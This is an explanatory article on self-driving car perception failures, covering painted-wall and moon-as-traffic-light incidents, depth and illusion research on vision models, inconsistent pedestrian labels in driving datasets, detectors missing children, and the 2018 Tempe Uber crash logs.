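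Days later another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. His wall had a printed image of the road on it and a truck behind it, so he braked by hand whenever the car did not. He first used a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, and FSD version 12.5.4.2. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) quotes him as saying he had to slam on the brakes on every run. A slightly newer version, 12.6, was available for that computer, though InsideEVs doubted it would have made much difference. Paul then tried a 2025 Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD version 13.2.8. Carscoops reported that it stopped by itself on every approach.

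The Cybertruck's success is evidence against the claim that cameras cannot detect such a wall. But the Cybertruck and the Model Y had different cameras, computers and software, so it is unclear what made the difference. The Model Y's failure is a little less certain than Rober's crash, because Paul braked while the car might still have reacted. He said its display never showed the wall. Futurism pointed out that drivers rarely encounter a wall like this, but that hundreds of thousands of cars might still have the older computer.

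### False alarms

Software that mistakes a picture for the real thing can fail to brake for a painted wall, or it can respond to something that isn't there.

In April 2021 a Tesla owner uploaded a video of his car stopping for a billboard photograph of a police officer holding a stop sign. Huckins (2024), in *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert*, reports that Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, saw this as an example of a critical weakness in modern AI. Better depth perception would not have solved the problem, because a real stop sign is flat too. The difference was that nobody had put the sign on the billboard to control traffic. Software could recognise this from the sign's size and height, its distance from any junction, or the fact that people in advertisements do not direct traffic.

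Real objects can also confuse a car when they aren't serving their usual function. Futurism's *Lunar Traffic Law* mentions another Tesla that became confused behind a truck carrying real traffic lights as cargo.

On 23 July 2021, Tesla driver Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car repeatedly identifying a low moon as a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". Levin covered the case for Business Insider in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, and added that owners had reported similar mistakes with billboards and Burger King signs. The moon shares a yellow light's colour and round shape, though it is not a picture of one. Unlike a traffic light, which grows and rises in the camera's view as the car approaches, the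 moon stays the same size and in the same direction.

In November 2018, a camera system in Ningbo, China, mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a jaywalker (Li, *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, South China Morning Post). The system was built to catch jaywalkers and display their faces on a large public screen, and it displayed Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric and appeared in the advertisement. Tang (2018) reported in Caixin that the police had acknowledged the error on the social network Weibo and said that they had upgraded the system. The software had identified the right woman, but Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* questioned its liveness detection, the check that a face belongs to a living person in front of the camera. A rule that ignored stationary faces would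 not have helped, because the bus was moving.

These errors have very different costs. Dong suffered a public accusation. Nelson said that his car did not slow drastically but moved with hesitation, according to Automology's *Tesla's Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*. Hitting a wall at 40 miles per hour could kill someone. If $C_m$ is the cost of missing a real obstacle and $C_f$ the cost of braking for nothing, a car that gives an obstacle probability $p$ should brake when

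$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.1%. But drivers pass billboards every day and may never meet a painted wall, so a car with such a low threshold might brake constantly. Tesla filtered radar echoes from overhead signs to avoid this problem, and that filtering may have contributed to the Williston crash. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence about what is a picture can reduce both.

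### Cues that expose a flat picture

The car's own movement provides one such cue. Suppose a point lies a distance $d$ ahead of a camera and $x$ to the side. If the camera's focal length is $f$, measured in pixels, the point appears $fx/d$ pixels from the centre of the image. When the car drives forward by $s$, that offset grows by a factor of

$$\frac{d}{d-s}.$$

As a car moves through a real scene, near things expand faster in the camera image than far ones. A painting on a wall facing the car expands at a single rate, because every point on it is the same distance ahead. A tree painted on a wall 40 metres away may seem to be 200 metres away. After the car has driven 10 metres, which takes just over half a second at 40 miles per hour, the painted tree looks a third bigger. A real tree at 200 metres would look only 5% bigger.

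The software has little time to use this cue. At that speed, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 23 metres, so a car 30 metres from the wall has about 0.4 seconds before it must brake. The cue is also weakest straight ahead, where the painted road disappears into the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a painted mark 5 pixels from the centre would have moved by less than 2 pixels. The cue is unavailable while the car is stationary, and a video screen can show a scene that expands convincingly by itself.

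Stereo vision compares two images taken at the same moment, so it works even when nothing moves. As the previous section explained, a point's disparity $z$ is $bf/d$, where $b$ is the distance between the cameras. Any flat surface satisfies an equation of the form $Ax + By + Cd = E$, where $y$ is height. Dividing by $d$, and writing $u$ and $v$ for the point's horizontal and vertical position in the image, gives

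$$A\frac{u}{f} + B\frac{v}{f} + C = \frac{E}{bf}\,z.$$

Disparity, the shift in a point's position between the left and right images of a stereo camera, changes at a constant rate from pixel to pixel across a flat surface. On a level road it shrinks to zero at the horizon, but on an upright wall facing the car it stays the same from top to bottom, whatever is painted on the wall.

In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately depth models handle such surfaces. They recorded 617 frames in 72 real scenes containing painted surfaces, printed pictures and screens playing video, using a stereo camera and a lidar-based depth camera that measured the true distances. They also used Booster, an existing dataset with many transparent and shiny objects. The table gives the share of pixels for which a model's disparity was wrong by more than five pixels.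 Only the last two columns come from Booster, so models can be compared fairly only within a column.

| What the model receives | Paintings, prints and screens | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image (three models) | 25–40% | 40–55% | 15–31% |
| Several views (DUSt3R and VGGT) | 37% | 50–56% | 12–18% |
| A stereo pair (five models) | 3–7% | 46–50% | 8–11% |
| A stereo pair, with a single-image estimate added | 4% | 36% | 4% |

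The single-image models did badly on pictures even after the researchers used the true distances to correct the models' overall scale. Stereo models did far better. More surprisingly, DUSt3R and VGGT did about as badly as the single-image models, although they can compare several views. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. Paul's Model Y also received changing views as it approached the wall, so its camera images may have contained evidence that its software did not use.

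Stereo vision fails when the two cameras match the wrong thing. They may match objects on the other side of a window, or the reflection in a mirror. Stereo vision also becomes less accurate with distance. If the cameras are 6 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wall at 40 metres shifts by 1.5 pixels between the two images and a real tree at 200 metres shifts by 0.3, a difference that a small matching error could hide.

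The last row of the table shows the researchers' own system, which combines stereo and single-image estimates. It uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to assess which estimate is more reliable in each part of the picture. The model's instructions focus on materials that cause errors in stereo matching, such as glass and mirrors. The system reduced errors on transparent surfaces but still got more than a third of those pixels wrong.

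Lidar is the most direct way to detect a painted wall or ceiling. Like stereo vision, it has trouble with clear glass, which lets most of the pulse through, and with mirrors, which reflect it away. Thick fog can also scatter the pulse before it reaches anything. Yao and colleagues treated lidar readings as the truth, so their experiment could not measure lidar's errors. Lidar alone also could not have prevented the billboard mistake, because a billboard and a real stop sign are both solid.

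Depth models can also learn from pictures that fool them. For *The 3D Mirage*, a study of flat surfaces that models interpret as three-dimensional, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements, and marked the areas where a correct depth map would be smooth. Every model they tested predicted bumps or hollows that did not exist. Including the surroundings sometimes helped. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a patterned stretch of road as flat when given the whole image, but predicted obstacles there when given only a close crop.

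The researchers then trained the model to flatten the marked areas and keep its original estimates elsewhere, adjusting a number of parameters equal to about 1.2% of those it already contained. On 47 scenes held back from training, this cut their measure of false relief by 94%. The model also improved on Yao and colleagues' pictures, where about 7% of pixels were wrong by more than five, close to the stereo models' results, compared with 31% for the ordinary Depth Anything V2. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserved the original estimates, the flattening spread into the background and distorted real objects. They have not yet tested the finished model on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where flattening a real hazard could cause a vehicle to miss it.

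### Illusion tests of vision-language models

A vision-language model might in principle recognise a mural from its setting, as a person would. Most tests of this ability use optical illusions rather than murals, and check whether a model bases its answers on what is in the image or on what such images usually contain.

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. People got 93.3% right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 69.2%. Telling models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, went from 55.0% to 54.9%. The researchers found that models often misread an image and then built plausible arguments on that mistake. However, some questions were poor tests of vision. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 88% of the questions about apparent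 motion without receiving the images, presumably because it could infer that a still picture does not move.

*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 650 unedited photographs of illusions that occur in everyday scenes, to make memorised answers less useful. Many of the roughly 3,000 questions required answers in the model's own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.4% right and GPT-5.5 got 59.2%.

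Models also classify ordinary pictures as illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer deceptive. For example, he replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. The three leading models of the time classified most of the altered pictures as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they classified nearly all the pictures that way.

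Shinozaki and colleagues compared models with people on the same task. In one genuine illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the fake version, the two circles really are unequal. GPT-4o described both the actual and the apparent sizes or colours correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. When tested on the fake versions of the illusions it had got right, it answered both questions correctly for only 14.3%, usually describing unequal sizes or colours as equal. Claude 3.5 got none of the fake versions right, while people got all of them right.

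Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* They generated variants of 27 illusions and gave a model credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the classic versions but 4.5% when the drawings were changed to make the usual answer wrong. When the researchers made the same changes to simpler drawings, without the features that cause the illusion, its score fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore had some trouble seeing the changes, but the much larger fall on the illusions suggests that it was also recalling the standard answer. Poor vision seemed to matter more in the older Qwen2.5 models.

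Newer models do much better on some of these comparisons. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked about physical fact, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. In drawings without the illusion, it almost always detected a real difference of 10%.

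When Watanabe asked how the figures looked, the models made the older error again for some of them. The Ouchi pattern seems to shimmer because the blocks in its centre and surround have different orientations. Watanabe gave every block the same orientation, which should remove the effect, but both models still almost always reported movement. They also usually reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose corner shapes faced outwards and no longer suggested one. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning before they answered included the illusion's name and its typical answer.

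## A child in a pedal car

A four-year-old might be pedalling a toy car along the edge of a residential street at walking pace when a self-driving car comes up behind at 30 miles per hour. The toy has a metal body, four wheels and a steering wheel, and its bonnet hides the child's legs. The self-driving car's camera images show a head and shoulders sticking up from something shaped like a very small vehicle.

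Everyone would agree that a painted ceiling is not the sky. The pedal car is a harder case because even people disagree about what to call it.

### Toy cars and the word "vehicle"

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles. He argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and, around it, a penumbra of cases that the word's meaning does not decide. A judge ruling on one of those cases must consider something else, such as the ban's purpose.

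Hart later called this open texture, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann had argued in 1945 that no definition of an everyday word can settle every case that might arise. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about how many grains make one. "Cat" seems precise, but Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and no existing rule for using the word covers that case.

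Hart's critic Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park safe and quiet may not apply to it. Fuller's argument fits the pedal car well, because a self-driving car needs a "pedestrian" category mainly to avoid injuring people, and a child in a thin metal toy is about as easy to injure as a child on foot.

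Official definitions conflict. The American National Standard for classifying road crashes, ANSI (2007), lists "pedalcar" with bicycles and tricycles as a pedalcycle, so a child in one is a pedalcyclist. Under the same standard, a child in a battery-powered toy car is a pedestrian, because a "motorized toy car" counts as a personal conveyance, a category that excludes anything with pedals. The city code of Portland, Oregon, instead counts anyone riding a tricycle or "a similar non-motorized vehicle" as a pedestrian, which would presumably include the child in the pedal car but exclude the one in the battery-powered car. NHTSA's *2024 FARS/CRSS Coding Manual for Pedestrian Bicyclist Crash Typing* (2026) lists a pedestrian crash type called "Play Vehicle-Related" under unusual circumstances.

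People apply these definitions after a crash, when they have time to look things up. A human driver behind the pedal car doesn't need a definition. The driver recognises a small child, knows that small children are fragile and may turn or climb out without looking, and brakes. Slowing down is best whether the thing ahead is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a very slow vehicle, so the driver can do it without deciding which it is. The category starts to matter when the best action depends on it, for example in deciding how much room to leave when passing.

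### Labels for people on wheels

Developers who train software on labelled data have to define "pedestrian", because their annotators need a rule. In Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, Cindy Grimm, an engineering professor at Oregon State University, gives the example of a customer who asks for a robot that can see an apple and pick it up. The developer writes a program that detects red pixels forming a rough circle, and the robot reaches for a picture of a hot-air balloon on somebody's shirt. Grimm calls "red" a slippery concept and writes that "detect a person" is "orders of magnitude worse". She recommends describing such systems in mechanical terms and listing their known failures. A pedestrian detector would then be described as a program that detects figures similar to those annotators labelled "pedestrian", and anyone relying on it would want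 to read the annotators' instructions.

Cityscapes has one of the clearest rules of the best-known driving datasets. Its *dataset overview* divides humans into "person" and "rider", and annotators choose by imagining that the human moves one metre and stops again. Someone who would walk that metre is labelled "person", while someone who "would use some device" is labelled "rider". The examples of riders include people on skateboards, in wheelchairs and in "cars without roof", so the child in an open pedal car is a rider.

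Many toy cars, however, have a plastic roof. Cityscapes annotators do not mark what is visible through a hole or a window in an object, so they include the driver of a roofed car in the label "car". If they applied this rule literally, they would not label a child in a roofed toy car separately either. An annotator might well notice the absurdity and label the child anyway, but the label would then depend on the annotator's good sense and not on the rule.

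KITTI, released in 2012, was the first large driving dataset to combine several kinds of sensor with three-dimensional labels. Researchers often use only three of its categories, which *AD-PT* (2023), a method for pre-training lidar software, lists as car, pedestrian and cyclist. A child in a pedal car fits none of them neatly. *SemanticKITTI* (2019) later labelled the individual lidar points in KITTI's recordings and published definitions of its categories. Its "person" category covers humans "moving by their own legs, sitting, or any unusual pose", provided they are not driving a vehicle. The child is sitting and moving by their own legs, but is also driving a vehicle of sorts, so the definition could be read to include or exclude them.

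Unlike Cityscapes, *SemanticKITTI* has no separate category for riders, because a single lidar scan contains too few points to distinguish a rider from the vehicle. It labels a rider and bicycle together as "bicyclist", and uses the same label for someone standing within arm's reach of a bicycle.

*nuScenes* (2020), recorded in Boston and Singapore, has 23 categories of object, including "adult", "child", "personal mobility", "stroller" and "wheelchair". An annotator could reasonably put the child in the pedal car under "child" or "personal mobility", and that choice determines whether the child is included in the dataset's public detection challenge. For the challenge, the organisers merged similar categories and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Personal mobility, strollers and wheelchairs became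 "void", which excluded them.

*data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 labels for adults but only 2,066 for children, 1,072 for strollers, 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for personal mobility. Children also fell far below the minimum of 10,000 labels for the challenge, and stayed in it only because the organisers merged them with adults. There are fewer distinct people than labels, because annotators labelled two frames per second. One person in view for ten seconds accounts for 20 labels, so the 395 personal mobility labels may represent only about 20 people.

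A detector loses no marks in the challenge for missing a wheelchair user, and it could lose marks for correctly reporting a human, because the answer key contains no pedestrian at that spot. A network trained only on the challenge categories may also learn to treat wheelchair users as background.

nuScenes also fixes each object's category for as long as it stays in view. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, explain that when they checked the labels, they expected an object's position and its attributes, such as activity and pose, to change over time, but not its class. This works well for lorries, which never turn into anything else. If the child climbed out of the pedal car and ran, the annotators would have to keep a label that no longer fitted or start a new track, as if one road user had vanished and another had appeared.

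The robotaxi company Waymo also publishes a dataset, *Perception*, in which the objects with three-dimensional boxes are "vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signs". A finer set of 28 categories, used to label individual pixels in some of the images, includes "Pedestrian Object". With these, an annotator might mark the child as a pedestrian and the toy as the pedestrian's object, which seems a sensible compromise, but an annotator drawing boxes has to choose a single category. More recent definitions leave the same gap. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as people "on foot" and bicycles as having two wheels, and adds a category for portable personal mobility vehicles. A child in a pedal car is not on foot, and the car has four wheels and is not very portable, so none of these categories fits well.

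These disagreements matter when developers combine datasets or test a network on a dataset it was not trained on. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) uses the term "label shift" for similar labels that cover different things. For example, nuScenes and SemanticKITTI differ on whether cycle lanes count as road or pavement. To compare lidar software across datasets, *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (2022) had to match their categories, and it grouped PandaSet's "personal mobility device" with bicycles and motorcycles as "2-wheeled". In nuScenes, the full name of the personal mobility category places it under pedestrians. *s4auto:P2Bicyclist*, a class in the road user vocabulary of the European standards body ETSI, includes wheelchair users, skaters and people on horseback as well as cyclists. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated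 Driving* (2023) describes the overall result as "limited class agreement". A network trained on several of these datasets could receive contradictory labels for people who look alike.

### From label to forecast

A wrong label causes harm only through how the prediction and planning stages use it. Waymo's motion-forecasting training data sorts road users into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and others, according to py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, a page of software documentation. The table shows how a simple driving system might treat the pedal car under each label. The speeds are averages for moving cars, bicycles and pedestrians in nuScenes, and the last two columns describe a hypothetical system.

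| Label | Average speed | Distance in 3 seconds | Forecast path | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.3 m/s | 3.9 m | Any direction, including into the lane | Slow down, leave a wide gap, give way at crossings |
| Cyclist or rider | 4 m/s | 12 m | Along the edge of the road | Wait behind, or pass with a gap |
| Vehicle | 6.6 m/s | 19.8 m | Along the lane | Follow at a distance, expect it to obey traffic rules |
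| Personal mobility device | No figure | No figure | Depends on the group it was merged with | Depends on the group it was merged with |
| Other or unlabelled object | None assumed | 0 m | Stays where it is | Steer around it, or ignore it if it seems harmless |

The forecast path matters more than the differences in speed, because a car can measure how fast the toy is moving. A category average for speed is most useful when an object has just come into view or is standing still. Suppose the car's software predicts that a small vehicle will keep to the edge of the lane, so the car passes it with a gap of one metre. A child who climbs out and walks towards the middle of the road at 1.3 metres per second will cross that gap in less than 0.8 seconds.

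At a junction where the self-driving car has right of way, its planner may predict that a pedal car classified as a vehicle will stop, but the four-year-old driving it doesn't know the rule.

"Vehicle" is still better than some labels, because cars normally keep their distance behind a slow vehicle, which would protect the child while the child stayed in the toy. A system that treated the pedal car as an unlabelled object might expect it to stay still, or classify it as litter that is safe to drive over. "Pedestrian" is also imperfect, because a pedal car cannot move sideways and may roll down a slope faster than anyone walks. The most accurate forecast would combine a vehicle's turning circle with a small child's judgement, and none of the labels in the table does that.

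A detector can also miss the child entirely because its probabilities are split between categories. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.35 to "pedestrian", 0.30 to "cyclist", 0.20 to "vehicle" and 0.15 to nothing of interest. If it reports only categories with a probability above 0.5, it will report nothing, even though its probabilities imply an 85% chance that a road user is there and a 65% chance that the road user is a pedestrian or cyclist. Adding the probabilities of related categories before applying the threshold would solve this. ETSI's vocabulary already has a suitable broad class, "VulnerableRoadUser", and Cityscapes groups "person" and "rider" together as "human". A planner could slow down as soon as the broad class was detected, then use the finer class to improve the forecast once it became clear. With open-vocabulary detectors, which accept descriptions in words instead of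 a fixed list of categories, someone would still have to choose descriptions that include the child.

Some systems pass on more than a label. Waymo's *utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) describes software that locates points on the body and uses them to improve forecasts of what people will do. Waymo's public dataset has 14 such points per person, including the nose, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. The pedal car would probably hide the hips, knees and ankles, but the visible points might still show that the child was twisting round or starting to stand up. That would be useful whatever label the child had, provided the software had first found a person.

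### The cost of a late decision

Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Once it starts braking, it stops in

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 12.8 \text{ metres}.$$

Each second of indecision before that adds 13.4 metres. The table applies this to a hypothetical case in which a child has stopped pedalling 20 metres ahead.

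| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 m | Stops 7.2 m short of the child |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.5 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 1 second | 26.2 m | Hits the child at about 21 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 32.9 m | Hits the child at 30 mph, without having braked |

The car has just over half a second to spare. Perception software usually produces several sets of results in that time, so one missed frame would rarely matter. A longer delay could arise if the software kept changing the category while the planner waited for a stable result. Repeated reclassification preceded the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

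Slowing down early gives the car more time to classify the child. At 20 miles per hour it would need only 5.7 metres to stop, so from 20 metres away it would have 1.6 seconds to classify the child before it had to brake, three times as long as at 30. To reach that speed by then, it would have to start braking about 45 metres from the child, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. Under the previous section's rule for braking, the required probability of an obstacle depends on how bad a false alarm would be. Braking gently for a discarded toy delays the car by a couple of seconds and is unlikely to cause a collision from behind, so it is justified on much weaker evidence than an emergency stop.

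### How often detectors miss children

All of this assumes that the perception software finds something to classify. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) considers a network trained to detect stop signs in photographs. It argues that the network is "*really detecting*" some complicated structural property of the images, S, and that the network's training gives no good reason to expect S to accompany stop signs in new photographs. A good test score does give such a reason for photographs like the old ones, but not for the pedal car. If the property that a pedestrian detector responds to includes a pair of legs, its success with people on foot is little evidence that it will detect a child whose legs are under a bonnet.

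The best available measurements are of children on foot. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. Four detectors were designed to find many kinds of object and four to find pedestrians. The images came from three collections and covered European and American cities by day and night. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult by appearance, and a third person settled disagreements. This produced 19,524 adult labels and 591 child labels.

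The researchers counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box and the correct box overlapped by more than half, measured by intersection over union, the score described earlier for sky masks. Their main measure was the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector failed to find:

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pedestrians found and $FN$ the number missed. The table gives the results from a revised version of the study published in 2024.

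| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
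| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported, from an earlier version of these results, that detection accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children. That figure is a difference in percentage points, and the ratio between the miss rates is larger than it suggests. On average, the detectors missed children 1.8 times as often as adults. The two most accurate detectors missed children about five times as often as adults, so better overall accuracy did not bring equal accuracy for children.

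Li and colleagues found that all eight detectors did worse on children than on adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Their finding on skin tone was much less stable. The university's announcement reported a difference of just over 7.5% in favour of light-skinned pedestrians, but in the revised version of the paper the average gap was 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

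The overall average slightly understates the age gap, which was 20.1 points across all images but 22.5 in daytime images and 25.5 at night. This can happen because detectors miss more people of every age at night, and the published averages imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images. The 63% miss rate for children at night is based on only about 70 labels, so it is much less certain than the daytime rate.

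Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. A smaller body covers fewer pixels. Children tended to have small bounding boxes, and so did the pedestrians that the detectors missed. If this is the whole explanation, the problem is image resolution, not a shallow concept. A good test would compare adults and children who take up equal space in the image. For example, a 1.1-metre child at 22 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 35 metres. If a detector still missed the child more often, its concept of a pedestrian would probably depend too heavily on adult proportions. Either way, the child is in more danger, because the car has 13 metres less in which to stop.

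The study can't show how a detector would handle the pedal car, because the annotators labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. A child whose lower half was inside a toy would probably not have qualified. The study also did not measure false alarms, so a detector's miss rate may be low partly because it reports doubtful cases as pedestrians.

The detectors worked on single images, so the percentages don't measure how often a self-driving car would fail to notice a child. A car collects many images per second and may also have lidar. The chance of missing a child in five consecutive images would be below 2% if each image gave an independent 44% chance of a miss, but the misses are not independent, because whatever makes a child hard to detect in one image, such as a low body or an unusual posture, is usually still there in the next.

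It is also unclear how far the results apply to commercial systems. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, told King's College London that carmakers do not publish the details of their pedestrian detection software but usually build it on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that it has the same problem. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company that trains on its own recordings and combines several sensors could have a much smaller gap, and only tests of its finished system would show whether it did.

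### Rare people in average scores

Children made up 2.9% of the labelled pedestrians in the study by Li and colleagues. If the detectors had found children as reliably as adults, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from about 24.3% to 23.8%. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* warns against relying on such averages. It also notes that current networks don't reach the detection rates of over 99% that safety would normally require.

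Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, suggests restricting a detector to conditions in which it performs well enough. For example, a developer might specify pedestrians between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away, with less than half of the body hidden. This is close to the mechanical description that Grimm recommends. The child in the pedal car is within the height limits, but the toy may hide more than half of the child's body. A developer who adopted these limits would know that the detector gave no assurance of recognising such a child, and that another part of the self-driving car would have to provide that assurance.

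Data for measuring any gap in the detection of wheelchair users have been scarce. *X World* (2021), a project on accessibility in automated driving, described people with disabilities as "entirely absent" from large-scale data. That is slightly too strong, since nuScenes has 503 wheelchair labels, but the organisers of its detection challenge left them out, so the challenge's results can't be used to calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users. *X World* also points out that combinations of rare conditions are rarer still. nuScenes has about one wheelchair label for every 414 adult labels. If one pedestrian in ten appeared at night, wheelchair users at night would account for roughly one label in 4,000. Unusual postures are also scarce. The nuScenes researchers found that pedestrians in their data were rarely sitting, as the child in the pedal car is.

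In November 2023, The Intercept reported that, according to leaked internal safety documents from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, its cars might not take extra care around children. The company had also encountered too few small road users to estimate the risk well, according to the report. In one test, a car struck a toddler-sized dummy with a side mirror at 28 miles per hour. Unlike in the failures that Li and colleagues counted, the car had detected the dummy but left it too little room. Cruise replied that it had the lowest tolerance for the risk of contact with children and gave them the highest safety priority, and that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, could have zero risk of a collision.

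## The pedestrian collisions in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

The Cruise car that struck a toddler-sized dummy in a test had detected it first. In the collisions in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, the cars' sensors also detected a woman on foot in good time, but the software mishandled the detection. Both cars kept detailed logs, so investigators could reconstruct the software's decisions to within a fraction of a second.

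### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking across Mill Avenue in Tempe, pushing a bicycle. The road had no crosswalk there, and the speed limit was 45 mph. A Volvo XC90 running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the Tempe crash. Poor sensing does not explain the crash. The system reported no sensor failure, and its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The street lights were on. When police restaged the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres.

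The software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". The table shows how it classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
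| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labelled Herzberg a "pedestrian". The label "bicycle" was understandable because she had a bicycle with her, and annotators following SemanticKITTI's rule about people within arm's reach of a bicycle would have labelled her a bicyclist. The predicted paths were much less accurate than the label. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road from left to right, and no forecast in the log matched that path.

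### How a new label erased her movement

The software based its forecasts on an object's goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object. It assigned goals by category. It normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

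Estimating a speed from positions takes at least two of them:

$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}.$$

Each new label left the software with only one recorded position for Herzberg, which is why "stationary" appears so often in the table. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, because that was the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle. The new history was then only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds long. She would have walked about half a metre at most in that time, probably too little to outweigh the assumed goal.

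The discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which, going by the NTSB's road measurements, began about 6 metres from that kerb. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a speed of nearly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would be about 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, and the car's lane ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres. These positions are approximate, but any steady speed between 1.1 and 2.1 metres per second would have put her in the car's lane when it arrived.

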